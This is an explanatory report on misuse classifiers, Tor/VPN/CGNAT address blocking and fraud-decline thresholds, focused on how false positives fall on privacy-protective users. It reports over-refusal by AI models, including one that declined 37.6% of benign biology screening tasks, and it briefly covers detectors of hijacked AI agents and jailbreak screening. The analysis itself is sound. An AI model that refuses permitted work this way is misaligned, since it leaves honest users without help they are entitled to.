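# AI misuse classifiers and privacy-protective users: who bears the false positives

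## What a false positive is and who counts as privacy-protective

Companies that offer AI chatbots, or sell other businesses access to AI models, police how people use them, mostly with automated systems. A misuse classifier is an automated system that labels a request, an output or an account as probable abuse of the service, such as a request for help with a nerve agent or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Classifiers miss some abuse and flag some people who have done nothing wrong. A false positive is a flag on a request or user that the designers did not mean to catch.

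A privacy-protective user is someone who withholds identity, location, history or purpose for any lawful reason. Those details would also help a provider tell an honest customer from an abuser. Without them, a reporter using a VPN (a service that relays internet traffic and so hides where it started) looks much like a fraudster using one. There is therefore good reason to suspect that privacy-protective users are wrongly flagged more often than others. For AI services this is still mostly a suspicion, because providers publish few error rates and none of the measured rates below separates people who withhold information from people who don't.

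### Where detection happens

A provider can look for misuse in the text, in the behaviour of the model that answers, and in the record of the account.

Classifiers that run alongside the main model check the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes one such system. A probe, which is a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the numbers the main model already computes as it writes, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the request and response together, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. A wrong call by the probe alone has almost no effect on the user because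 it leads only to a closer look, so Anthropic can let the probe fire often.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover the assistant's memory, attached files, web search results and material from connected apps, as well as what the user typed. A student who uploads a toxicology paper can therefore trigger a flag with a sentence someone else wrote. A text classifier on its own has no information about the user, but Anthropic mentions "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, without listing them.

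The model that answers can also refuse requests, because developers train it to. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions that would enable violence while still answering historical, factual or preventive questions about it. The model relies on the conversation and cannot independently check what users say, including what they say about themselves. Refusing a benign request is called over-refusal, and how often a user encounters it depends heavily on the model. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. On the benign sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6%.

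An account-level risk score estimates abuse from a user's network, device, payment and history rather than from any single request. Providers want one because some abuse is visible only across many messages, each of which may look harmless alone. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, describes scoring customers on how often and how severely their prompts trip the content classifiers, and on signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists signals unrelated to content, including logins from unexpected locations or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. OpenAI presents these alerts as protection against stolen accounts, and says they may affect access to some features. Someone whose VPN changes their apparent city every morning could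 plausibly trigger the unexpected-location signal even though no one has stolen their account.

The consequences of a flag vary widely in severity. The mildest is a refusal. A provider may also use fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user gets a notice and an answer from one of the company's Opus models. OpenAI sometimes delays a response while it runs a further check. Its help page on these checks warns that an account with many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests may temporarily face them on every request, whatever the topic, but says that a notice does not by itself mean the user broke the rules.

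Providers apply heavier measures to accounts and organisations. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business that repeatedly sends high-risk requests through the company's API receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model. Providers also ban individuals, and OpenAI may extend a ban to a person's other accounts. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to provide a physical government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie.

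### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how a classifier performs in use. The base rate is the share of all requests or users that are abusive. The detection rate is the share of abusive cases that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. People often confuse the last two, but a classifier with a tiny false positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something.

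Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive, and its classifier has a 95% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate.

| | Abusive sessions | Benign sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 50,945, or just under 2%. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f:

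precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Improving detection hardly helped because the result depended mainly on the false alarm rate. The same holds for the invented AI service. Catching all 1,000 abusive sessions would leave precision just under 2%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to about 16%.

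*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. One detector scored 0.879 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when attacks made up 2% of cases, it gave about twelve false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 11.7% when all the innocent cases were plainly benign. It fell to 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", cases that were not successful attacks but that the detectors flagged more often than ordinary ones. Privacy-protective users may well be the hard negatives of a misuse classifier, though the study did not look at them.

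For the same reason, a good result on a test set is a poor guide to live use. Test sets are often half harmful and half harmless, unlike the traffic on any real service. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mix of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore also calculates precision for traffic that is only 1%, 5% or 10% harmful. The false positive rate does carry over if the harmless half of the test resembles real traffic, and some published rates are high. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), the general-purpose model Mistral Large, used as a misuse detector, wrongly flagged 10.6% of harmless prompts, plus or minus about 5.6 points. At that rate, the invented service would flag roughly a million honest sessions.

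Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.05% measures a different quantity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all production queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the same number as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are close only because nearly all traffic is harmless. Because wrong flags are a subset of all flags, 0.05% is a rough ceiling on the false positive rate for that month. It doesn't measure precision, since most of those flags could have been correct, or hardly any.

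The definition of a false positive also varies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines it as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, which includes "dual-use" work such as virology that can serve medicine or weapons. If a vaccine researcher's virology question is sent to a weaker model, the classifier is working as intended and the flag is not a false positive, even though an honest user gets a worse answer. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some probably benign requests as a safety margin, and it does count those as false positives. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) uses the term for a different error. It discusses software that decides whether to let people back into locked accounts, and a false positive there means letting a hacker in.

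An overall false positive rate can hide differences between groups. If a tenth of the invented service's benign sessions come from people who use privacy tools, and the classifier flags 2% of those sessions and about 0.33% of the rest, the overall rate is still 0.5%. But people who use privacy tools receive about 20,000 of the 50,000 wrong flags, or 40%, and an honest person in that group is about six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one outside it.

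Anthropic has measured a similar gap, but between subjects rather than kinds of user. Its earlier system raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points overall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder set. The paper attributes these errors mainly to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger ones made fewer of them for the same resistance to attack. Better classifiers could therefore help chemists, but it is less clear that they would help someone on a VPN, because analyzing text more accurately reveals nothing new about a hidden address.

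The provider can reply to the 40% figure that abusers also have reasons to hide. Suppose half of the 1,000 abusive sessions come through privacy tools, and the classifier catches 95% of abusive sessions wherever they come from. Then about 2.3% of the flags on privacy-tool users are correct, against 1.6% of the flags on everyone else. The classifier's precision is therefore slightly better for privacy-tool users, even though its false positive rate for them is six times as high. Someone who cares about what happens to honest people will look at the false positive rate. The criterion that this rate should be equal across groups is called predictive equality.

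### Four ways of holding something back

"Privacy-protective" covers several behaviours that reach different layers of detection, and they are not equally voluntary.

Withholding purpose is the most common form of privacy protection, and it is usually unintentional. People ask a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous together and don't add that they have a toddler. Others have a duty not to explain. A defence lawyer asking how a type of fraud works may be unable to describe the client's case, a doctor may not be allowed to share a patient's details, and a journalist checking a leaked document about a weapons programme has a source to protect. Errors in these cases are likely to come from text classifiers and the model's own refusals, because a question with no stated purpose can be assessed only by its topic.

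Hiding the network origin of a connection affects the account-level score. People do this with VPNs or Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteer-run computers so that no single one can link a user to a destination. They use these tools to get past state censorship, to keep an employer or internet provider from logging what they read, or to stop a violent former partner from finding out which town they have moved to. Many other people have a shared or distant address without choosing to hide their origin, because their company routes all staff through one VPN or their internet provider uses carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address.

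Location can also make it unclear whether a ban is a false positive. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for a ban. Someone who hides that they live in an unsupported country has broken the provider's terms, however good the reason, but someone in a supported country whose VPN happened to exit in an unsupported one has not. The provider can't tell these two users apart by IP address alone.

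Some people avoid accounts or data retention. A woman who shares a phone with an abusive husband may want no saved history for him to find. A hospital or law firm may want zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. The person typing often has no say in that decision, which the organisation's lawyers make. Providers have said that having less information affects how they handle prompts. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024, its *Start using ChatGPT instantly* announced that the company would block their prompts "in a wider range of categories". This difference is deliberate, so the same question could be answered for someone with an account and blocked for someone without one. Microsoft warns that abuse detection "may be less accurate" for business customers who opt out of human review. Neither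 company gave an error rate.

Unusual writing is only sometimes a privacy measure. A whistleblower might reword every sentence so that colleagues cannot recognise the style, which clearly qualifies. But most people whose text a classifier treats as unusual are writing in a second language or a dialect, have dyslexia, or use dictation software that garbles their words. They are not withholding anything, so strictly they fall outside the definition of a privacy-protective user. They belong in the comparison because they may face the same kind of error due to a trait they cannot set aside at will.

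Whether a user has a choice matters because it determines which remedies are available. "Turn off the VPN and try again" is reasonable advice for someone avoiding targeted advertising. A customer behind carrier-grade NAT cannot follow that advice, while someone hiding from a former partner can follow it only by taking a risk that the provider cannot see.

### How often, and at what cost

The false positive rate counts every error equally, but errors differ in how much harm they do. After a fallback on Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from a model that is still very capable. An extra OpenAI check makes the user wait. A user who rewords the question and gets through loses only a minute, and a service could make thousands of such errors and do less total harm than one wrongful ban that destroys a week's work.

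However, a small difference in error rates per session can become a large one per account, because account-level systems count flags. In the invented example, honest privacy-tool users are wrongly flagged in 2% of their sessions and other honest users in 0.33%. If the provider suspended any account with three flags in 100 sessions, and flags struck at random, about 32% of the honest privacy-tool users would be suspended, against about 0.5% of the others. The sixfold difference per session would become nearly seventyfold per account. The true ratio could be quite different, because providers do not publish their exact rules and real flags cluster, since a person keeps the same job, network and way of writing. But any rule that acts on repeated flags will tend to widen the gap.

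False positives do far more harm when they lead to account bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. These totals show scale but can't serve as an error rate, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal and many of the banned accounts may have no honest person behind them. The only evidence of what a single case might look like comes from individual complaints. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user reports losing an account for "cyber abuse" after using ChatGPT to summarise job applicants' work histories. The post gives only the user's side, but if it is accurate, a recruiter lost a work tool because of text that other people had written.

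Some penalties are also hard to undo. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can send a safety identifier, a code that lets OpenAI tell their end users apart. OpenAI may block a single identifier after what it considers a clear violation, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. A user who thinks an extra check was a mistake can send a thumbs-down, but OpenAI says this does not immediately lift checks on the account. For repeated blocks, it asks for a support request with the time, the exact message and a redacted description of the task.

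Such remedies are harder on some people than on others. For most customers, an identity check means finding a passport and taking a photograph. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds the images. It says it can view the records when it needs to, and uses them only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations. A reporter who opened an account under a pseudonym to protect a source may find those terms fair and still be unable to accept them, because the check would tie a legal name to the account.

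## Tor, VPNs and shared internet addresses

An account-level risk score can include the internet address a user connects from. AI companies say little about how much weight they give it, and complaints from people who blame a VPN for a suspended account can't establish that weight. Websites have screened visitors by address for much longer, and researchers can test this from outside by requesting a page through Tor or a VPN, requesting it again over an ordinary connection, and comparing the results. These tests cover ordinary websites, so applying their results to AI services requires some inference.

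### How an address gets a bad reputation

Every request on the web carries an internet (IP) address, which the site uses to send its reply. A reputation system keeps a score for each address. When spam, password guessing or a scan for security holes comes from an address, its score gets worse, and sites that use the system start to challenge or refuse later requests from it. This works well when each address belongs to a single household or office.

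On Tor that assumption fails. Traffic leaves the network through machines called exits, and a site sees only the exit's address. In 2015 about 900 exits served more than 2 million daily users, an average of over 2,000 people per exit. The load is uneven because Tor sends more people through faster exits. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, estimated that one long-running exit carried about 59,000 users at a time. Its operator received an abuse complaint roughly once every six days. A site that blocked the exit after one complaint would have shut out tens of thousands of people over what may have been one abuser.

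Complaints are a poor measure of abuse, though, because many victims never write to the operator. Singh and colleagues found no emails from Cloudflare or Akamai, two large companies that carry and filter traffic for other websites, even though both block many Tor users.

In *The Trouble with Tor* (2016), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that the company gives each internet address a threat score based on the requests that come from it. For most visitors, Cloudflare can override a bad score if it has seen their browser behave normally on other sites, even if they are in a coffee shop where all the other customers are hackers. It can't do this for Tor users because the Tor Browser is designed to prevent anyone from recognising the same browser twice, so Cloudflare has to judge them by the address and the content of the request alone.

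If an AI company requires a login, it can use a customer's account history much like the browser's record. Months of ordinary use could outweigh an address with a bad reputation, if the company chooses to count them. Someone who opened an account yesterday through a VPN has no such history, so if AI companies do weigh addresses, new and anonymous users probably suffer most.

Some blacklists include Tor exits as a matter of policy, whether or not anyone has used them for abuse. Singh and colleagues call this proactive blacklisting, as distinct from reactive blacklisting, which follows an incident. They found that 7% of the commercial blacklists they studied were proactive. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, two of the 84 lists added new exits within three hours of their appearing and kept them listed for as long as the exits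 ran. This is easy to do because Tor publishes the addresses of its exits. One public list by default included all 256 addresses in the same block as an exit, so it could also affect people who have nothing to do with Tor.

### What happens to Tor users

*Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic measurement of this blocking. In the first of two tests in August 2015, the researchers tried to connect from four Tor exits and three university machines to about 3.7 billion addresses, nearly all of IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. Many machines go on and offline for ordinary reasons, so the strictest count kept only the 52 million addresses that answered all three university machines on all seven days of the test. Depending on the exit, between 1.2% and 2.6% of those addresses never answered Tor. The researchers estimated that at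 least 1.3 million addresses refused connections from a Tor exit that they would otherwise have accepted.

A looser count gave 12% to 15%, but it included large internet providers in China and Iran, where national censorship may explain much of the blocking. The stricter figure is therefore a better measure of blocking by websites defending themselves against abuse.

The second test is closer to what a person would notice. Khattak and colleagues requested the home pages of the 1,000 most visited websites, as ranked by the company Alexa, through every available Tor exit on five days. They counted a site as treating Tor users differently if its page loaded normally without Tor but returned an error through it. On average, 3.67% of sites met this definition. Without Tor, no more than six of the 1,000 sites returned an error on any day.

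That average doesn't show how much a user's access depended on which exit they happened to get. No site blocked every exit. About 16 sites blocked more than 60% of exits, around 69 blocked between 10% and 50%, roughly 150 blocked fewer than 10%, and more than 700 blocked none. So nearly a quarter of the sites turned away some Tor users, and a person who got an error could often get in by switching to another exit.

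The researchers also asked whether sites were blocking Tor on purpose. A site with a policy against Tor should block all exits alike, while one that reacts to abuse should block old and busy exits more, because those have had more chances to carry it. They found no significant effect of age or traffic across all the sites together, but they did find an effect on the three sites they examined individually. On change.org, a petition site that used Cloudflare, each extra day of an exit's age multiplied the odds of a block by 1.003, which roughly triples the odds over a year. Neither of the two Cloudflare sites they examined blocked any exit younger than about 30 days, which fits a system that treats an address as neutral until abuse comes from it.

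Khattak and colleagues then looked at nearly a year of tests by volunteers for the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which monitors censorship. Each test requested a page twice within seconds, once with Tor and once without. Of 1.7 million pairs, only the Tor request failed in 6.8% and only the ordinary request failed in 1.8%. Cloudflare produced about 70% of the error and CAPTCHA pages that only Tor users got, so one company's setting can change how a large part of the web treats anonymous visitors. (A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.) During the year, Cloudflare's share of blocked requests dropped suddenly while other blocking stayed the same, possibly because the company changed a policy.

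Testing only home pages underestimates how often sites block Tor users. Google's home page opened through every exit, but Google refused searches through 23% to 40% of them. Singh and colleagues therefore built a crawler that could also search and log in. It found discrimination on 20% of front-page loads from the 500 most visited sites, and more often when it tried to search or log in. Part of the fivefold increase over the figure from two years earlier reflects the change in method, because the new crawler also detected subtler obstacles and the team showed that the older method undercounted. According to Lantern's summary, shopping and social networking sites blocked the most, with half of them blocking more than 60% of the exits studied.

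More recently, in *ReporTor*, Micallef, Cartier and colleagues (2026) built a plugin that lets people report problems anonymously from inside the Tor Browser. The five of them tested it by using that browser as their default for a month, and filed 119 reports about 84 web addresses. A report could name several problems. Unreachable pages appeared in 61% of the reports, CAPTCHAs in 18%, broken content in 17% and timeouts in 5%.

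Micallef and colleagues traced the unreachable pages to two causes. Some sites block Tor outright. These include sites such as Airbnb that use an Akamai bot-detection product, and their owners may not know that it blocks Tor. Other sites use abuse detection that isn't aimed at Tor but repeatedly blocks it because exits carry so many people's traffic. They write that Cloudflare still doesn't block Tor by default, but that its scoring leads to disproportionate blocking.

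The study can't give a false positive rate because nobody counted the pages that worked. It probably undercounts problems too, since the authors usually reported a repeated problem only once and sometimes switched browsers for sites they knew would fail. The paper appeared in 2026, but the browsing took place in November 2022. The study shows that the kinds of obstacle measured in 2015 still existed seven years later, but not whether they had become more or less common.

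### VPNs

VPN users also share addresses, though these usually have fewer users and a better reputation than Tor's. Singh and colleagues found that 88% of Tor addresses appeared on at least one commercial blacklist, compared with 69% for the VPN service HMA and 9% for another, VPNGate. The reputation a VPN customer inherits therefore depends heavily on the provider.

Sites don't necessarily act on these lists. Biazin do Nascimento and Roos tested this directly in *Measuring the Accessibility of Popular Websites While Using Mullvad VPN*, a 2021 bachelor's thesis project at Delft University of Technology. Their crawler requested 3,000 popular home pages on each of five days, once through Mullvad, a Swedish VPN, and once over a Dutch home connection. It compared screenshots, so it could catch block pages and CAPTCHAs sent without an error code. Sites appeared to block 146 of the 15,000 requests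 made through the VPN, or 0.97%.

Even that may be too high. Each day, 30 to 34 of the 3,000 pages failed on the home connection but loaded through the VPN, which the researchers attributed to network trouble. That is about 1%, the same as the rate for pages that failed only through the VPN. They concluded that any blocking of home pages was too slight to distinguish from ordinary connection failures.

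They then took 1,000 sites that had not blocked the VPN and requested two more pages from each. Of these sites, 1.38% blocked a home page or an inner page, and they report a statistically significant difference from the home connection. The result is plausible, since Google's treatment of Tor searches followed the same pattern, but it is weak evidence. The two crawlers were two to three hours apart by then, so a site that was briefly down could look as if it blocked VPNs. They also tested only one VPN, a well-regarded one, and did not log in to any site. Singh and colleagues found that Tor users had the most trouble when logging in, which is what most people do first on an AI service.

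### How much abuse comes through Tor

All of this is reasonable if nearly all traffic through Tor consists of attacks. Prince wrote that 94% of the Tor requests Cloudflare saw were "per se malicious", meaning automated requests designed to harm its customers, such as comment spam, fake ad clicks, content scraping and vulnerability scans. He added that far more of Cloudflare's customers had manually blocked Tor addresses than had manually allowed them.

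The Tor Project, which maintains Tor, replied in *The Trouble with CloudFlare* that the 94% figure was unlikely and asked for the method behind it. It suspected that Cloudflare was labelling all traffic from an address as malicious if the address had ever sent spam. If so, the figure would largely restate the reputation scores it was supposed to justify. The Tor Project also cited research in which an exit typically ran for 30 days before it got a bad reputation, which it then kept for the rest of the study. Prince's post doesn't explain how Cloudflare produced the number, so readers can't confirm or dismiss the objection from what the two sides published.

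Other companies produced very different figures.

| Company | Tor traffic judged bad | Other traffic judged bad | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 94% | not given | Harmful automated requests, including spam and scraping |
| Distil Networks | 48% | 38% | Traffic that broke its rules for legitimate use |
| Akamai | 0.26% (1 in 380) | 0.009% (1 in 11,500) | Attacks over unencrypted connections |

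Singh and colleagues collected several of these estimates. eWEEK, a technology news site, reported that Distil's 48% covered other proxies as well as Tor, and that the attacks Akamai counted were more focused and smaller in volume than those Cloudflare saw. The restriction to unencrypted traffic comes from *Traffic Statistics of a High-Bandwidth Tor Exit Node*. In *The Akamai slide Alec posted*, Fifield (2016) quotes the computer scientist Ian Goldberg, who pointed out that Akamai's wording seemed to describe 1 in 380 exit addresses rather than requests. On that reading, the figure would have meant about three exits in the whole network, which Goldberg found hard to believe.

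If Akamai's figure counts requests, a Tor request was about 30 times as likely to be an attack as a non-Tor request, but only 1 in 380 Tor requests was an attack. If a site blocked all Tor traffic, 94% of the requests it blocked would be abusive by Cloudflare's count and about 0.26% by Akamai's. The rule's precision depends almost entirely on what the company counts as abuse.

Counting requests also exaggerates how many people are abusive. Suppose 1,000 people use an exit. Ten of them run programs that send 77,550 requests each, and the other 990 load 50 pages each. The programs then account for 94% of the requests, even though only 1% of the people are abusive. Distil's chief executive told eWEEK that a few users can easily create a large volume of malicious traffic. Akamai found that Tor visitors were as likely as anyone else to make a purchase.

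Both sides can therefore be right, since a site owner paying for servers cares about requests and the Tor Project cares about people. For an AI company, which matters more should depend on the kind of abuse. Someone copying a model's answers in bulk needs many requests, so volume limits would catch much of that without judging addresses. A person who wants help with a weapon may need only a few requests, and none of the Tor figures measures how common such people are behind an exit.

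The volume of the attacks also suggests a gentler remedy than blocking. Singh and colleagues found that most attacks from Tor generated a lot of traffic, and argued that sites could detect them by that pattern without identifying anyone. Prince objected that much harm needs only ordinary page requests, which look the same whoever sends them. Cloudflare settled on CAPTCHAs. It let site owners decide how to treat Tor, but smaller customers could only require a CAPTCHA, not block Tor completely.

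It is uncertain how heavy that burden was. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) describes the evidence that Tor users get more CAPTCHAs, and harder ones, as anecdotal. But Prince conceded that the puzzles Google supplied for Tor users were among the hardest, because Google also saw a lot of malicious traffic from Tor. He wanted people to be able to prove once, anonymously, that they were human, and Cloudflare later helped develop a tool for this called Privacy Pass.

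### What the browser adds

Bot detectors also examine the browser. A script on the page collects technical details that together form a fingerprint. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) lists some of the details that hCaptcha, a widely used CAPTCHA service, collects: screen resolution, the number of plugins, the file types the browser handles, and whether it supports touch, canvas (drawing on the page) and WebAssembly (a format for running fast programs).

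A detector can use these answers to recognise a browser it has seen before and trust it more if it has behaved well, as Cloudflare does for the visitor in the coffee shop. It can also look for answers that contradict each other. If a program identifies itself as a phone but has no touch support, the identification is probably false.

Privacy tools limit what a detector can learn about a browser. The Tor Browser gives the same browser version for everyone and a less precise time, so that its users look alike. This leaves the detector with no individual record to rely on. Other tools block the scripts that collect this information, and the missing data could indicate either a crude bot or a careful person.

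The blocking can also prevent people from proving they are human. In a blog post, *On Cloudflare's "The Trouble with Tor"*, one user explains that Firefox's strict tracking protection stopped Google's CAPTCHA from loading fully, because its blocklist classed Google's servers as trackers. When he used that setup with Tor, Cloudflare's supposedly mild challenge blocked him completely. This is only one person's report, but Micallef and colleagues found similar failures. Of their reports that mentioned CAPTCHAs, 70% also described the page as inaccessible, and the comments describe puzzles that never ended and puzzles whose servers didn't respond. They also found that some pages that seemed merely broken in the Tor Browser were missing files that servers refused to send it but sent to ordinary Firefox.

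Khattak and colleagues sent their requests with a Python program rather than the Tor Browser, so their older figure of 3.67% mostly reflects how sites treat the address. Someone using the Tor Browser also has an unusual browser fingerprint, and the 3.67% doesn't include any effect from that.

### Shared addresses that nobody chose

Carrier-grade NAT also makes many people share an address, even though they aren't trying to hide. IPv4, the older address system, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, and in the internet's early years the largest blocks went mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Providers elsewhere had more customers than addresses, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind each address, and most of those customers don't know they share one.

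In October 2025 two Cloudflare researchers, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, examined what this does to them. They first had to find the shared addresses, since nothing in a web request marks one. They used three kinds of public evidence:

- Over 9,000 measuring devices in homes and offices traced the route to their own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the device was behind one.
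- Many providers put "cgnat" or a similar abbreviation in the public name of an address or in its registration record.
- VPN and proxy addresses came from public directories, and from subscribing to VPN services and noting which addresses they assigned.

This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN or proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier on Cloudflare's traffic logs to distinguish the three groups. The most useful clue was the variety of the traffic. A thousand households sharing an address use many kinds of device and visit unrelated sites, while a single machine scanning the web may send as many requests, but they all look alike. On addresses held back for testing, the classifier was right 98% of the time. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it mistook for CGNAT.

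Giotsas and Fayed then compared how Cloudflare's systems and customers treated the addresses. Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. At the median address, the share of requests labelled as bots was 4.8% for CGNAT and 4.7% for the rest. The mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7% against 13.1%. Some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, which raises their mean, while most CGNAT addresses stay below 15% because many ordinary people also use them.

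CGNAT addresses were nevertheless rate limited three times as often as others. Rate limiting slows or refuses requests from an address that sends too many in a given time, and Cloudflare's customers set those rules for their own sites. If a shop allows 100 requests a minute from each address, a family of three making 10 requests each stays well under the limit. Twenty strangers browsing at the same rate behind one CGNAT address make 200 requests and exceed it, even though none of them has misbehaved or been mistaken for a bot. An AI service that capped free use by address would have the same effect.

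Cloudflare concludes that its bot scores are not biased against CGNAT users and that the harm comes from its customers' rules. The first conclusion needs some caution because these rates, like Anthropic's 0.05%, include every flag, right or wrong. If CGNAT addresses really carry fewer bots, the 4.8% flag rate for them could include more mistakes than the 4.7% rate elsewhere. Cloudflare was also judging its own product. The rate-limiting result is firmer, but it doesn't show that a CGNAT customer is three times as likely to be slowed down, because it counts addresses rather than people and a busy address has more opportunities to exceed any limit.

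The burden very probably falls on poorer countries. Giotsas and Fayed found that much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT, and that the number of different browsers behind each address was highest in Africa. They didn't report rate limiting by region, so the regional harm is an inference from two separate findings, though a strong one.

People behind CGNAT have a better claim to relief than most VPN users, who know they share an address and usually chose to. Cloudflare's classifier can distinguish the two groups, and the company says it wants to reduce the harm to people behind CGNAT and may treat other kinds of sharing differently. But sites could then become more lenient with CGNAT addresses while staying as strict as before with VPN addresses. A mobile customer in a country that censors the news could be treated fairly until she turned on a VPN to read censored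 news.

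## Fraud detection: how the threshold is set and who is wrongly declined

When someone applies for an account online, a bank can see their internet address, as a website can, along with their name, email address, device details and some financial history. It eventually learns whether an accepted applicant was a fraudster. Researchers have used such records to measure how often fraud detectors turn away honest people, and which people they turn away. These records cover customers of banks and shops, not users of AI services.

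### The cost rule

Suppose a classifier estimates that an application has probability p of being fraudulent, and that its estimates are accurate on average. Call the cost of rejecting an honest applicant C_FP and the cost of accepting a fraudster C_FN, and treat correct decisions as free. Rejection is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Acceptance has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Rejecting is cheaper when

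p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a shop loses $10 of profit when it declines an honest order and $190 when it ships a fraudulent one. Its threshold is a fraud probability of 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. Nineteen in twenty customers who score exactly 5% are honest, but declining them all costs the shop no more than accepting them all.

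The $10 doesn't include the harm to the customer, who may miss a flight or spend an hour on the phone. If that costs the customer $40, a wrong decline costs $50 and the threshold rises to 50 / (50 + 190), or about 21%. A shop that counts only its own losses will decline orders with a fraud risk between 5% and 21%, even though those declines do more harm than good once the customer's loss is counted. But missed fraud can also harm the owner of the stolen card. If that adds $200 in losses per fraudulent order, the threshold falls to about 11%.

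For AI misuse, harm to outsiders could matter more than harm to customers. Wrongly refusing a chemist hurts the company little and the chemist somewhat more, but if a classifier misses someone building a weapon, strangers suffer nearly all the harm. For the most serious requests, counting the harm to everyone could justify a lower threshold for refusal than the company would choose for itself.

The right balance also depends on the product. Bursztein explains that Gmail sends only 0.05% of good mail to the spam folder and accepts letting 0.1% of spam through, because users hate losing an important message and can delete spam in a second or two. For account recovery, Bursztein instead recommends turning away some real owners to keep hackers out.

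Wrongful declines also hurt firms, because annoyed customers leave, but some customers are worth more to firms than others. According to FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders*, the highest-spending fifth of card accounts made up 70% of purchases and roughly 75% of wrongly declined purchases, both by value. FICO, which sells fraud software, presents this as a reason for banks to be more lenient with big spenders. By the same logic, a bank has little reason to be more lenient with a new customer who has no history.

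*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) describes a related conflict between cardholders, who most want to avoid wrong declines on essential purchases, and banks, which want to catch the frauds that would cost them most. Better data or modelling won't easily settle whose priorities should come first.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Real fraud records are rarely public, so *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) released the Bank Account Fraud datasets. These are six sets of a million artificial applications each, modelled on eight months of real applications to a large bank. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The fraudsters in the real data impersonated someone or invented a person to open an account, then ran up the credit line that came with it.

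The researchers chose 30 informative features, added random noise to the real records and grouped ages and incomes into bands. They then trained generative models, which learn patterns in data to produce new examples, and kept the one whose output worked best for training and testing fraud detectors. They discarded any artificial application that exactly matched a real one. The artificial data lost some detail. With the same limit on false positives, detectors caught 75.4% of fraud in the original data but only about 56% in the artificial data.

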